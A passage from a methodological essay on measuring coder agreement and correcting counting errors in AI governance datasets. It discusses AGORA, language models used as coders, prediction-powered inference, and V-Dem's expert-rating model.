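Percent agreement is high in AGORA partly because most codes are absent from most documents. The *Jaccard index* leaves out these shared absences by dividing the number of codes that both coders applied to a document by the number that at least one of them applied. If one coder applies "bias", "transparency", "evaluation" and "disclosure" to a bill, and another applies "evaluation", "disclosure" and "fines", they share two of five codes, so the index is 0.4. Percent agreement over all 77 codes would be 74 ÷ 77, or 96 percent.

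The published AGORA figures allow a rough estimate. Agreement of 91.4 percent means that the two pairs disagreed about 6.6 codes per document. If each pair applied 10.2 codes to an average document, they shared about 6.9 codes and applied about 13.5 different codes between them. The Jaccard index would be about 0.51. If one pair applied a code to a document, the other pair would have about a two in three chance of applying it too (6.9 ÷ 10.2).

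The index makes no correction for chance, so coders can raise it by agreeing on a few very common codes. It is also undefined when neither coder applies any codes, which can happen in AGORA because some documents have none. *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff's paper on a program for analyzing texts, adapts alpha to sets of codes instead. It measures disagreement as the number of codes that only one coder applied, divided by the total that the two applied. For the bill above, this is 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43. Krippendorff then compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance.

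A single score for all codes can hide codes that nobody applies consistently. Artstein warns in a separate chapter that overall coefficients may mask differences between labels, items and annotators. Agreement on AGORA's codes ranges from 15 out of 21 to perfect, but the paper doesn't identify the codes with the lowest agreement. Someone counting evaluation requirements needs the agreement score for "Evaluation", because an average that includes "Transportation" is little help.

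The simplest solution is to publish four numbers for each code: how many documents both coders marked, how many each marked alone, and how many neither marked. Readers can then calculate whichever coefficient they prefer. For AGORA, this would take a table with 77 rows.

### How little 21 documents can show

Researchers should report a confidence interval with any coefficient calculated from a sample of documents. For G, Gwet's formula gives a standard error of 2√(A(1 − A) ÷ n), where n is the number of documents. On AGORA's lowest-scoring code, coders agreed on 15 of 21 documents. This gives a G of 0.43 with a 95 percent interval from 0.04 to 0.81, so the code could be close to useless or quite reliable.

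The formula fails for codes with perfect agreement because it gives an interval of zero width. If the coders' true rate of disagreement on a code were 13 percent, they would still have about a 5 percent chance of agreeing on all 21 documents.

Rare codes may not appear in the sample. A code that applies to one document in 20 has a 34 percent chance of being absent from 21 random documents. If neither pair marks it in any of the documents, percent agreement, G and AC1 are all 1, even though the pairs haven't shown that they can recognize it. Kappa and alpha are undefined because their formulas divide zero by zero. This could explain some of the perfect scores in AGORA's test.

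Kappa is very unstable in samples of this size. In Gwet's simulations with 20 cases and 95 percent prevalence, its standard deviation was about 0.39, though the usual formula estimated only 0.18. AC1's standard deviation was 0.06, which Gwet considers an advantage. But 20 cases include on average only one from the rare category, so they provide almost no evidence of whether coders can recognize it, and the interval should be wide to reflect that.

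Even 100 documents can be too few to estimate agreement precisely. For the table at the start of this section, Gwet's formulas give an interval of 0.87 to 0.99 for AC1 and 0.21 to 0.87 for Scott's pi, which is almost identical to alpha here. Narrowing the interval for pi to 0.1 on either side would take more than 1,000 documents.

Hayes and Krippendorff recommend *bootstrapping* for alpha. A computer repeatedly draws samples from the coded data, with replacement, and recalculates alpha each time. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. Researchers should draw whole documents when estimating an average over many codes, because one confusing law can cause disagreements about several codes.

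Feng and Zhao report that alpha exceeds Scott's pi by (1 − pi) ÷ 2n, so the same pattern of answers scores slightly higher in a smaller sample, which they see as rewarding small samples. With 21 documents and a pi of 0.54, the difference is only 0.01, much less than the uncertainty from having so few documents.

### Where 0.667 and 0.80 come from

Researchers often call data reliable if alpha or kappa is above 0.80, and accept values from 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio trace these thresholds to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis. Jean Carletta brought them into computational linguistics in an influential 1996 article, and many people in the field came to treat them as a standard. Krippendorff had described the lower threshold as "highly tentative and cautious", and later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". In a 2002 textbook, Kimberly Neuendorf found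 that everyone would accept 0.90 and most people would accept 0.80, but that people disagreed greatly about lower values.

Medical researchers often use a more lenient scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values from 0.4 to 0.6 count as "moderate" and values from 0.6 to 0.8 as "substantial". The example code's alpha of 0.54 is moderate on this scale but too low on the stricter one. Artstein and Poesio conclude that deciding what level is adequate is "little more than a black art".

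The thresholds also depend on the coefficient. Krippendorff proposed 0.80 for alpha, but the same code scores 0.93 on AC1 and passes easily. Applying his threshold to AC1 is a much weaker test than the one he proposed.

It helps to work out what an agreement score means for the claim at hand. For a code with 7 percent prevalence, an alpha of 0.80 means that each coder does not mark about a fifth of the documents the other marks. At 0.667, the share is almost a third. Either level of disagreement could be acceptable to a legislative aide looking for precedents, but not to a researcher reporting that the number of marked documents rose by 10 percent in a year, unless the errors stayed the same from year to year.

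It also matters whether coders disagree at random or in a pattern. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) examined the 0.80 threshold for data used to train language software. In their simulations, as Artstein and Poesio summarize them, software could learn well from unreliable data if the disagreements were random, but had trouble with quite reliable data if the disagreements followed a pattern. Patterned disagreement can also distort comparisons between groups of documents. If two coders disagree only about Chinese regulations, the overall alpha could be acceptable even if a comparison of China with the United States contained a serious error.

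Researchers who want a threshold should compare it with the whole interval. In Hayes and Krippendorff's newspaper example, alpha is 0.76, with an interval of 0.71 to 0.81. They calculate a 95 percent probability that the true value is below 0.80, but only a 1 percent probability that it is below 0.70.

### Settling disagreements before measuring them

In AGORA's test, each annotator-validator pair discussed and settled its disagreements before the team compared the two pairs. The reported agreement is therefore between pairs and doesn't measure how often two individuals disagree.

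This design makes sense because every finished record in the archive comes from such a pair, so comparing pairs tests the process that produces the published data. However, it doesn't test whether the codebook is clear enough for people to apply on their own. Krippendorff warns that settling uncertainties by consensus makes agreement deceptively high. AGORA's coders could also search a shared collection of earlier questions and answers, and refer hard cases to the project's leaders. An outside team with only the codebook might agree less often.

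Suppose the two coders in the example discuss their six disagreements and settle five, three as "yes" and two as "no". Percent agreement rises from 0.94 to 0.99 and kappa from 0.54 to 0.93, although the codebook is no clearer than before. The final codes may well be more accurate, since discussion catches oversights, but discussion can also let the more senior or confident coder get their way.

Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues argue in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* that texts can be ambiguous enough for coders to disagree without either being mistaken. Laws are often ambiguous, sometimes on purpose. If a bill tells an agency to "review" its AI systems "as appropriate", one coder might reasonably see a requirement to evaluate them and another might not. If the coders then agree to record a requirement, users of the data can't tell this bill from one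 with an explicit duty to test. Keeping both original answers would let researchers count the requirements with and without the doubtful cases.

AGORA's validators already review annotators' codes. If AGORA saved the codes as they stood before that review, it could publish how often validators changed each code. These figures would understate disagreement, because a validator who sees an existing answer may accept it without thinking the question through, but they would cover every document in the archive instead of 21.

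### How to run a reliability study

Most projects do not meet Krippendorff's requirements. Artstein and Poesio list common shortcuts in their own field, such as adding rules during coding and using long-term collaborators as coders, who may agree because they know what the study is for. The following design avoids these problems and would be feasible for an AI governance dataset.

1. **Finish the codebook first.** The coders should have written instructions that don't change during the test, and any training should be documented so that others can repeat it. If the authors later rewrite a definition, they need to test that code again. AGORA's 2024 result doesn't automatically carry over to coding by segment, for example, because coders then make a separate decision for each part of a law.

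2. **Choose coders whom other teams could replace.** Krippendorff recommends at least three, selected by stated criteria, without close ties to one another or an interest in the result. People who wrote the codebook are a poor choice, since they know things that it doesn't say.

3. **Draw a fresh random sample.** It should exclude documents that the team used to write definitions, choose examples or train coders. It should also include enough documents of each type and from each jurisdiction that the study covers, since coders who agree on American bills may not agree on Chinese regulations.

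4. **Add documents for rare codes.** Krippendorff's guideline is that each category should be common enough in the sample to produce at least five agreements by chance. Taken literally, a code with 7 percent prevalence needs 5 ÷ 0.07², or about 1,000 documents. A cheaper option is to sample marked and unmarked documents separately. If a first coder has marked 70 of 1,000 documents, a second coder could read all 70 and a random 100 of the other 930, without knowing which are which. Each unmarked document then counts 9.3 times in the results. If the second coder marks 40 of the 70 and three of the 100, alpha is about 0.55. The estimate for the unmarked documents is still rough, but the second coder has read 170 documents instead of 1,000.

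5. **Keep the coders apart.** They shouldn't see each other's answers or discuss the documents until everyone has finished. Questions about the instructions should go to the study's organizer, who records them as possible faults in the codebook.

6. **Calculate agreement on the original answers.** For each code, researchers should publish the four counts for every pair of coders, along with alpha and its interval. They can add AC1 or percent agreement, as long as they name each coefficient correctly and give its formula.

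7. **Decide in advance what happens to codes that fail.** The authors could rewrite the definition and test it on new documents, merge the code with a neighboring one, or keep it for searching but leave it out of published counts. Retesting on the same documents would mostly show that the coders remember the discussion. Only after this step should they settle the remaining disagreements for the final dataset.

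## Using language models as coders

Most teams can double-code a few hundred documents by hand, but not many thousands. Researchers therefore increasingly put the codebook into a large language model's prompt and have the model code the whole archive. A model that misreads a definition can repeat the error across the entire corpus, whereas a misreading by one coder on a human team affects only the documents that person coded. However, researchers can rerun a model on the same documents as often as they like to see how changing the prompt's wording affects the coding.

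### From the prompt to the codes

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, describe a full pipeline of this kind. They wanted to know which of MIT's 24 AI risks the world's largest listed companies publicly acknowledge. They took the 100 largest companies and a random 100 of the next 900, and collected 539 annual reports, policies and other documents. They then searched these for 165 terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "prompt injection", and found 7,085 passages.

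OpenAI's GPT-5.2 first coded whether each passage acknowledged any AI risk, then which risks it acknowledged. An acknowledgement was a statement by the company recognizing that an AI risk exists or is relevant. This excluded descriptions of AI products, general remarks about risk with no link to AI, and the views of outsiders such as shareholders. For every code, the model had to supply a quote from the passage and a confidence rating.

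The quotes make the model's coding much faster to check. A text search will reveal any quote that the model invented, and a reviewer can compare the others with the definition. For example, Intel warns that people can manipulate language models to spread "misinformation, phishing emails, or social engineering attacks". GPT-5.2 correctly coded this sentence as fraud and scams, but the sentence also mentions misinformation, and the taxonomy has a separate subdomain for disinformation. A reviewer with the quote can notice this. But if the model finds no risk in a passage, there is no quote to review.

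A human reviewer then made the final decision on each company and risk, using the model's codes, the quotes, the passages and the original documents. This should catch most false alarms, but it is less likely to catch omissions because the reviewer starts from what the model has marked. The study's main finding is that 32 percent of the 100 largest companies, and an estimated 62 percent of the largest 1,000, acknowledge no AI risk. Any acknowledgement that the search terms or the model missed would make these figures too high. Someone could check for this by reading all the documents of 20 randomly chosen companies that have no codes. If none of the 20 acknowledged a risk, the researchers could be 95 percent confident that the pipeline was wrong about fewer than one in seven such companies.

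Researchers should save the exact prompt and model version. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that when policy analysts use commercial models to score AI legislation, the results vary with both the prompt and the model.

### Comparing a model with people who disagree

To test a model, researchers usually compare its codes with *reference codes* from people. Saeri and colleagues had people independently code a random sample of 500 passages, stratified by whether the passage acknowledged any risk. The results varied with the pair of coders:

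| | Model and human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|
| Any risk acknowledged? (Cohen's kappa) | 0.64 to 0.88 | 0.43 to 0.72 |
| Which risks? (average Jaccard index) | 0.51 to 0.76 | 0.48 to 0.64 |

People who agree with each other at a kappa of 0.43 are a poor standard for anything. Yet the comparison can still be informative if coders make their errors independently. Suppose one coder is right with probability *a* and another with probability *b*. On a yes-or-no question they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

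agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If two equally accurate human coders agree on 82 percent of passages, each must be right 90 percent of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If the model agrees with each of them on 86 percent, it must be right 95 percent of the time, since 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. A model that agrees with people more than they agree with each other is therefore more accurate than they are, and researchers can calculate this without knowing the correct answers.

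But coders' errors often aren't independent. For instance, a misleading keyword may lead both people and the model to the same wrong code. People's answers may also vary around a shared misconception. A model whose codes match the typical human answer will then agree with each person better than they agree with one another, while repeating the misconception. The figures from Saeri and colleagues are therefore good evidence that GPT-5.2 was about as consistent with the human coders as another human would have been, but much weaker evidence that the codes are correct. The ranges also overlap, so the model didn't always agree with people better than they agreed with one another.

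The low agreement between humans also matters for the final results, because people decided every case. A second reviewer could recode a sample of the companies to show how much the 32 percent depends on the reviewer.

A model can look better than it is when its agreement with a consensus is compared with the reviewers' agreement with each other. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers classified ten AI incidents separately and then settled their disagreements. The team compared eight models with this consensus and used the reviewers' agreement before the discussion as the human baseline. That baseline is too low. If each reviewer is right 90 percent of the time and the consensus is always right, the reviewers agree with each other on 82 percent of cases, so a model that is right only 82 percent of the time would appear as accurate as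 the reviewers. It would be fairer to compare a third reviewer with the consensus, or the model with each reviewer's original answers.

### How "governance failure" became a leading risk

The MIT project that coded AGORA's documents illustrates what a small pilot can miss. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, October 2025) presented the pilot. The team worked with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown center that runs the Emerging Technology Observatory. According to CSET, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team then used the model to code more than 950 documents. "Governance failure" was one of the three most covered risks in the results.

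The MIT AI Risk Initiative later added a note to its website saying that this conclusion could not be used because the model's understanding of governance failure was "not correct enough".

Six documents are enough to rule out a very bad model but not to find a fault in one code out of 24. If a model wrongly applies a code to one in five documents that lack it, it has a 26 percent chance of making no such mistake in six of those documents. A sample of six may also contain no examples of a rare code.

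The definition is at least partly responsible for the error that the note attributes to the model. It describes governance failure as inadequate regulation and oversight that fail to keep pace with AI. A bill that bans biased hiring software clearly covers the risk of discrimination, because it acts against it. By the same logic, a bill that creates an AI oversight board covers governance failure, because it acts against inadequate oversight, and so does almost every other AI law. The team didn't intend the model's reading, but a careful person with only the definition might have reached it too.

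In April 2026 the team published an update, which covers more than 1,000 documents according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). The team replaced a five-point coverage scale with the three-point one and rewrote the prompts to make the model less overconfident, according to the newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven (*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*). The model still tended to code broad terms such as "risk management" as governance failure. A coarser scale removes disagreements between neighboring scores, but it can't fix this error, because the correct score is "no coverage" on either scale.

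The scoring rules that Hung and colleagues published address the problem by giving no credit for governance structures unless the document explains how they might fail. But the results are hard to reconcile with this rule. Of their 684 federal documents, 267 (39 percent) were still scored as covering governance failure, and 107 of these got the top score, more than for any other risk. It would be surprising if so many bills and agency documents explained in detail how oversight might fail.

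The rules may also conflict. To get the top score, a document must describe comprehensive measures against the risk, with clear procedures. When the risk is governance failure, those measures are mostly governance structures, which don't count by themselves. A coder could reasonably give a detailed oversight law either the top score or none.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's dashboard again lists governance failure among the most covered risks. The Initiative warns that the model codes too much when a document contains governance-related language, and that the scores show broad patterns rather than precise measurements. It is running a fuller validation study and uses spot-checks to find and correct errors until then. Spot-checks are a sensible way to improve a prompt, but people tend to check whatever looks odd, so they can't give an error rate unless the team picks the documents at random.

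The bottom of the ranking has been steadier. AI welfare, multi-agent risks and the devaluation of human effort were the least covered risks in the pilot and still are. Hung and colleagues report multi-agent risks in only nine of 684 documents, so even if all nine codes were wrong, the model would have misapplied the code to only about 1 percent of documents. The count doesn't show how many documents covering multi-agent risks the model missed.

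### Weak models and weak codebooks

Developers have released stronger models since all of these tests, and switching to them will eliminate only some of the errors. Researchers can find out which ones by running several models on the same codebook, then running one model on several versions of the codebook.

The incident tracker team tested four Claude models from Anthropic (Opus 4.6, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6), two from Google (Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. When they ran each model three times on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94 percent of the time on average and Haiku 4.5 did so 69 percent of the time. The instructions were identical, so this difference comes from the models.

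On the risk levels of the EU's AI Act, however, Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Gemma 3 and GPT-5.2 agreed with the human consensus less than chance would predict. These models come from three companies, so their shared failure suggests a fault in the instructions. The older Sonnet 4 didn't fall below chance, so using a newer model didn't fix the problem. The team had Opus 4.6 read the reasoning behind the wrong answers and propose five clarifications to the prompt. Opus 4.6 reached the human baseline on every taxonomy once the team added all five.

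This result is encouraging but tentative. With ten incidents, one changed answer moves exact agreement by ten percentage points. The team also revised the prompt on the same incidents it used for scoring, so the clarifications may partly fit those ten cases. The team plans to set aside human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

Some codebook faults are simple mistakes. The appendix by Hung and colleagues swaps the labels of two risks, so "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" appears above the definition of cyberattacks and weapons, and vice versa. This may be only a printing error, perhaps from the two numbering systems that the MIT project has used. But if the prompt contained the same mismatch, even a perfect model couldn't determine which risk to code.

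The paper reports fraud in 160 documents and cyberattacks and weapons in only 112, although 415 of the documents mention national security. Labels attached to the wrong counts would explain this odd result. The finding that few documents on fraud mention finance might then actually be about documents on weapons. Someone with the original prompt and data could quickly check whether the labels are wrong.

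| What researchers see | Likely source | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Different codes when the same model reads the same text again | Model | A stronger model, or several runs |
| Evidence quotes that aren't in the document | Model | A text search for every quote, or a stronger model |
| Errors that disappear with a stronger model and the same prompt | Model | The stronger model, with new tests |
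| The same error from several companies' models | Codebook, or habits the models share | A clearer definition, tested on new documents |
| Experts who disagree when they have only the codebook | Codebook | A rule for the disputed cases |
| A code that depends on facts outside the text, such as whether a bill passed | Input | Legislative records supplied with the text |

A stronger model can even make a codebook fault worse, since it may apply a bad definition more consistently than a weak model did.

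### When models agree with one another

Some researchers use several models and treat their agreement as a sign of quality. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) tested how far different models agree on a *crosswalk*, a comparison of two documents under shared headings. They compared the research agenda of Britain's AI Security Institute with nine other documents, including South Korea's framework act on AI and a US executive order, under 15 headings such as data quality and safety evaluation.

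ChatGPT-5.2 extracted the relevant activities from all ten documents. Five other models then scored how similar the activities were, from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical). The five models were Mistral Large 3, Qwen3 Next 80B, Gemma 3 27B, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron Nano 3 30B, all smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026. They received the same prompts, but their scores differed substantially, especially for watermarks and other ways of identifying AI-generated content.

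Three AI safety researchers also scored two of the nine pairs. Their scores were similar, but the models' scores differed from theirs by one to two points on average, and two points separate "limited overlap" from "largely aligned".

Even the human scores weren't fully independent of the pipeline, because the three researchers worked from its extracted activities, summaries and comparisons. If ChatGPT-5.2 overlooked an activity, the human and model scorers probably missed it too. Because a heading automatically scores zero if either document has no activity under it, one such omission could produce perfect agreement among all five models. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) makes the general point that agreement on a distorted signal is agreement on the distortion.

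Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining models, for instance by majority vote. If five models are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, the majority is right 94 percent of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time, and the unanimous votes make the codes look more trustworthy than they are. Models that read the same ambiguous definition will probably share some errors. It is safer to have people read documents on which the models disagree, and some on which they are unanimous.

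Agreement also depends on the type of question. Caban coded 55 papers about the evaluation of AI agents and had three models code them too. The four coders reached an alpha of 0.83 on whether a paper reports any chance-corrected agreement statistic, which can mostly be checked by looking for one. Deciding whether a paper's agreement statistics suit its design takes judgment, and the share of papers with a problem ranged from 61 percent to 84 percent depending on the coder. Caban reports this range as well as the main estimate of about 80 percent, and researchers who build AI governance datasets could easily do the same.

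### How small error rates distort a count

Two error rates determine how far a count is off. *Sensitivity* is the share of documents with a code that the coder marks, and *specificity* is the share of documents without it that the coder leaves unmarked. Suppose 5 percent of an archive's 20,000 documents require companies to report AI incidents, and a model codes them with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95:

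| | Requirement present | Requirement absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model marks it | 900 | 950 | 1,850 |
| Model doesn't mark it | 100 | 18,050 | 18,150 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |

The model classifies about 95 percent of the documents correctly, but it assigns the code to 9.25 percent of them when only 5 percent should have it, and more than half of those assignments are wrong. False positives outnumber false negatives here, as they usually do for rare codes.

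Coding errors also distort trends. If the true share doubled from 5 to 10 percent, the coded share would rise from 9.25 to 13.5 percent, an increase of less than half. If the true share stayed at 5 percent but the researchers switched to a model with a specificity of 0.99, the coded share would fall from 9.25 to 5.45 percent, and readers might think that legislators had lost interest in incident reporting. A team that changes models therefore needs to recode the old documents with the new model.

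Researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for every code that they intend to count.

### Correcting the estimate

With both rates in hand, researchers can work backwards from the coded share to the true one. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which comes from medical screening, does this:

true share = (coded share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 ÷ 0.85 = 0.05, which is correct.

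In practice, researchers can only estimate the model's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose experts code a random 400 of the 20,000 documents and find the requirement in 20. The model marked 18 of those 20 and 19 of the other 380, so its estimated specificity is 0.95, give or take about 0.02. That uncertainty alone means the corrected share could be from about 2.5 to 7.4 percent. For a rare code, the formula can give a negative share if the estimated specificity is too low. The formula also requires the error rates to be the same in the tested documents as in the rest, so rates from American bills can't safely be used to correct a count of European regulations.

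**Prediction-powered inference** takes a more direct route. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to calculate valid confidence intervals from many model predictions and a smaller set of trusted labels, without assuming anything about how the model works. For an average, the estimator, which *PERRY* (2025) also sets out, is

estimate = average model code in the archive + average of (expert code − model code) in the sample

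Each code is 1 if the requirement is present and 0 if it isn't. In the sample, the experts coded 20 documents as 1 and the model coded 37 as 1, so the correction is (20 − 37) ÷ 400 = −0.0425. The estimate is 0.0925 − 0.0425 = 0.05.

But the experts' 400 codes already give 5 percent on their own, so the model is worth using only if it narrows the interval:

| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
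|---|---|---|
| Model codes, uncorrected | 9.25% | – |
| Expert codes only | 5.0% | 2.9 to 7.1% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.0% | 2.4 to 7.6% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5.0% | 2.8 to 7.2% |
| Same, with the model's codes at half weight | 5.0% | 3.4 to 6.6% |

The 20,000 model codes add nothing here if they are given full weight. The model made 21 errors in the sample, while only 20 documents had the requirement, so estimating its errors is no easier than counting the requirements directly. *PPI++* (2023) points out that the original method can produce a wider interval than the expert labels alone if the predictions are inaccurate. Its own version in effect gives the predictions less weight when they are poor. In this example the best weight is about one half.

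A model with a specificity of 0.99 would help much more, shrinking the ordinary prediction-powered interval to about 3.8 to 6.2 percent. Without the model, experts would need to code about 1,300 documents to get an interval that narrow.

**Design-based supervised learning** is for researchers who want to explain why a code applies to some documents and not others, as well as count how often it applies. Suppose someone asks whether long laws are more likely than short ones to require incident reporting. The true share is 5 percent for both, but the model's specificity is 0.98 on short laws and 0.92 on long ones, because long laws contain more text that could mislead it. The model would code 6.4 percent of the short laws and 12.1 percent of the long ones as requiring incident reporting, and a regression on its codes would find an effect of length that doesn't exist.

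*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) solves this by correcting the codes before the regression. Experts code a random sample in which every document has a known chance of selection. A document outside the sample keeps its model code. A document in the sample gets

corrected code = model code + (expert code − model code) ÷ chance of selection

If experts code a sample of 400 documents out of 20,000, each document has a 0.02 chance of being sampled. When the model marked a sampled document and the expert didn't, the document's corrected code is 1 − 1 ÷ 0.02 = −49. The correction is this large because each sampled document stands for 50 in the archive. The model marked 1,850 documents in the whole archive and, within the sample, 17 more than the experts did, so the corrected codes add up to 1,850 − 17 × 50 = 1,000, the true number. If researchers use the corrected codes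 as the outcome in a regression, the false effect of length disappears on average, since the experts' sample includes both long and short laws.

In tests on 18 classification tasks with language models, the method had little bias, and its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. It covers only codes used as the outcome of a regression, and it assumes that the whole corpus is available from the start. For a growing archive such as AGORA, researchers would need to have experts code a sample of the new documents as well.

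These corrections take little work, even for an existing dataset. Hung and colleagues call for ways to carry uncertainty about the model's codes into the final estimates, and the governance failure code would be a good place to begin. Experts could read random samples of 100 from the 267 documents that have the code and 100 from the 417 that don't. If they accepted the code for 40 documents in the first sample and found two in the second that should have had it, the corrected total would be 267 × 0.40 + 417 × 0.02, or about 115 documents, which is 17 percent of the corpus instead of 39 percent.

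These methods all move the estimate toward the experts' codes, so the result depends on how the experts read the definition. If they believed that any law creating an oversight board covers governance failure, the corrected figure could stay near 39 percent, though it would now have a proper confidence interval. The experts would need to agree on whether such laws count, and write the answer into the codebook, before they read any documents.

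## Making codes comparable across countries and languages

Suppose a Brazilian researcher codes Brazil's AI laws, a German researcher codes Germany's, and the German researcher finds more binding duties. German law may impose more of them, or the German researcher may just be readier to call a duty binding. Adding a second coder from each country wouldn't show which explanation is right, because the coders within each country could agree perfectly while applying a different standard from the other pair.

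Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg, has the same problem on a much larger scale. More than 4,200 experts rate political conditions for it, and most rate only one country. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) explains how the project turns these ratings into scores that are comparable across countries.

### How one situation earns both a 2 and a 3

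V-Dem asks experts to rate political killings by the state on a scale from 0 (systematic) to 4 (none). A 2 means that killings happen occasionally, and a 3 means that there are a few isolated cases. Usually, about five experts independently rate each country for each year. They can't look up the answer because governments hide such killings, and they may differ on where to draw the line between "occasionally" and "a few isolated cases".

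The model assumes that each country has a true level of freedom from political killings in each year, *z*, on a continuous scale. An expert perceives this level with some random error and then picks the rating whose range contains the perceived level. The limits of these ranges are the expert's *thresholds*, and they can differ from one expert to another. The probability that an expert gives the rating *k* is

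P(rating = k) = F((τₖ − z) ÷ σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − z) ÷ σ)

Here τₖ₋₁ and τₖ are the lower and upper limits of the expert's range for *k*, σ is the size of the expert's typical error, and F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, which is normal in the standard version. The range for the lowest rating has no lower limit, and the range for the highest has no upper limit.

Suppose two experts look at a country where *z* is 0.5. Both have a σ of 0.5, but one is stricter:

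| | Range for a 2 | Range for a 3 | Chance of giving a 2 | Chance of giving a 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict expert | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 68% | 16% |
| Lenient expert | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 16% | 68% |

The strict expert will probably give the country a 2 and the lenient expert a 3, even though both perceive it equally well. If strict experts rated one country and lenient experts rated another just like it, the second country's average would be about one point higher.

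Experts also differ in σ. Someone with the strict expert's thresholds but a σ of 2 would give this country a 2 only 20 percent of the time. Their ratings contain much less information, so the model gives them less weight. Since nobody can observe *z*, the model estimates an expert's reliability largely from how well their ratings follow those of others who rated the same cases.

V-Dem's experts give several northern European countries the top rating for every year since the Second World War, often by applying one rating to the whole period. Counting each year as a separate agreement would make these experts look extraordinarily reliable, so the V-Dem team treats any stretch of years in which no expert changed their rating as a single observation.

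### Linking experts in different countries

The equation alone can't distinguish strict experts from bad conditions. If one country gets a 2 and another a 3, conditions may be worse in the first country, or its experts may be stricter. To find out which, researchers need experts from both countries to rate some of the same material.

V-Dem gets this overlap in several ways. *Bridge coders* rate a second country over a long period, and *lateral coders* rate several other countries for a single year, usually 2012. But many experts don't feel able to judge a foreign country, so since 2016 V-Dem has also used *anchoring vignettes*. These are short descriptions of imaginary countries, without names or dates, that any expert can rate. If the strict expert gives a vignette a 2 and the lenient expert gives it a 3, the difference can't come from conditions in their own countries. With several vignettes,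 the model can estimate each expert's thresholds and put both countries on the same scale.

Good vignettes are hard to write. In 2018 V-Dem replaced the worst-performing vignettes, about 20 percent of its total. Researchers can learn little about experts' thresholds from a vignette if the experts can't agree on whether it describes a better or worse situation than the next one.

With little overlap, the results depend more on assumptions. The model pulls each expert's thresholds toward the average for their country, and each country's average toward the world average. Pemstein and colleagues admit that they set the strength of this pull somewhat arbitrarily, after much experimenting.

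The starting point for each country's score also matters. When the team started every country from the middle of the scale, the model lowered the Netherlands' high post-war scores. The Dutch score even fell in 2013 and 2014, the only years when every expert agreed that there were no political killings. The team now starts from the experts' average rating and lets the model adjust it. This fixed the Dutch scores, but for a country with few links to others, it effectively assumes that the country's experts use the same thresholds as everyone else, an assumption the model was supposed to avoid.

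Experts' standards can also depend on the period they know best. V-Dem's historical experts rated the 19th century and the years from 1900 to 1920, which other experts had already rated. Many of the historical experts gave those 20 years higher ratings than the others had, probably because they were comparing them with worse times. V-Dem corrects for the average difference. It also asks new experts to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000, so that they have the whole period in mind when they rate recent years.

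AI governance has a short history, but a coder who started in 2019 may consider a voluntary ethics code strong, while one who started after the EU's AI Act may consider it weak. New coders could begin with a few old documents, which would take an afternoon.

V-Dem advises users that a difference between two scores is unlikely to be measurement error if their confidence intervals don't overlap. The published dataset gives 68 percent intervals. If two independent, equally precise estimates have intervals that just touch, a difference that large would arise by chance about 16 percent of the time. Strong claims about how two countries differ therefore need wider intervals.

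### One coder for each party manifesto

The Comparative Manifesto Project has no such overlap. It estimates parties' policy positions by having people code the sentences of their election manifestos, but nearly every manifesto is coded only once, by a single coder. For *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2012) asked trained coders to code the same sample manifestos, then compared their codes with one another and with the project's own. They concluded that misclassification was a serious problem throughout the dataset and that the project should simplify its categories.

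A few misclassified sentences can change a comparison between countries. Suppose a party's score is its percentage of right-wing sentences minus its percentage of left-wing ones. A manifesto with 30 percent right-wing and 20 percent left-wing sentences should score 10. If its coder puts a fifth of the right-wing sentences in a neutral category, the score falls to 4. A party in another country with a true score of 7 would then seem further to the right if its coder was more accurate.

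Recoding experiments are good at exposing differences between coders because everyone codes the same text, but this requires every coder to be able to read it. An experiment with a manifesto in one language can't show whether the person who codes Turkish manifestos uses the same standard as the person who codes Swedish ones.

Another approach is to assign texts from every country at random to the same pool of coders, so that a strict coder affects all countries alike on average. In *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis* (2016), Benoit, Conway and colleagues distributed political texts among many non-experts and got results comparable to those of experts. For AI laws, coders would usually have to work from translations, and non-experts may find legal language harder than the language of manifestos.

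### When all the experts may have changed together

Bridge coders and vignettes reveal differences between experts, but they are much less useful if all experts change their rating standards in the same direction. That possibility is behind a recent dispute about whether democracy is declining worldwide.

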